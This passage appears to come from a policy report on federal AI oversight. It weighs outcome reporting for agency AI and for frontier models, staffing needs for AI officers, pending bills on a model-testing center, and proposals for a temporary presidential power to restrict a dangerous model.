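Agencies could report how often high-impact AI makes mistakes, how often staff overrule it, and how many appeals succeed. This is probably the most valuable of the four remedies for agencies' own AI, because auditors have mostly learned about missing paperwork and know very little about harm. The cybersecurity agency already tracks false detections by its tool for finding personal information, so this reporting is feasible for at least some systems.

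Agencies would need to interpret the numbers carefully. Early results can mislead, as they may have with the IRS's partnership model. A low appeal rate might mean that a system rarely makes mistakes, or that people don't know a machine was involved. Agencies could avoid some of these problems by having experts recheck a random sample of cases.

For frontier models, the most useful outcomes to report would be dangers that testers found before release and incidents that happened afterward. Comparing the two would show what the tests were missing. But outcome reporting works poorly for rare disasters, because the government would want to prevent the first one.

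#### Dedicated staff

All of these remedies require skilled staff. Langevin argues that agencies need procurement specialists, privacy experts and program managers who understand AI, as well as people who can evaluate models. Some chief AI officers are career officials with their own technical staff, while others are filling in temporarily or have unrelated duties and little support. GAO found that nobody at the IRS was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency.

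Congress is considering more stable arrangements for testing developers' models. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would put CAISSI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, also has provisions on the center. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warns that more money might not give the center the authority to do its job.

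None of the four remedies specifies who should be able to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict one, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That would address the complaint about improvised export controls, but it would do nothing about agencies' own AI, where officials are reluctant to use the power they already have to stop a system.
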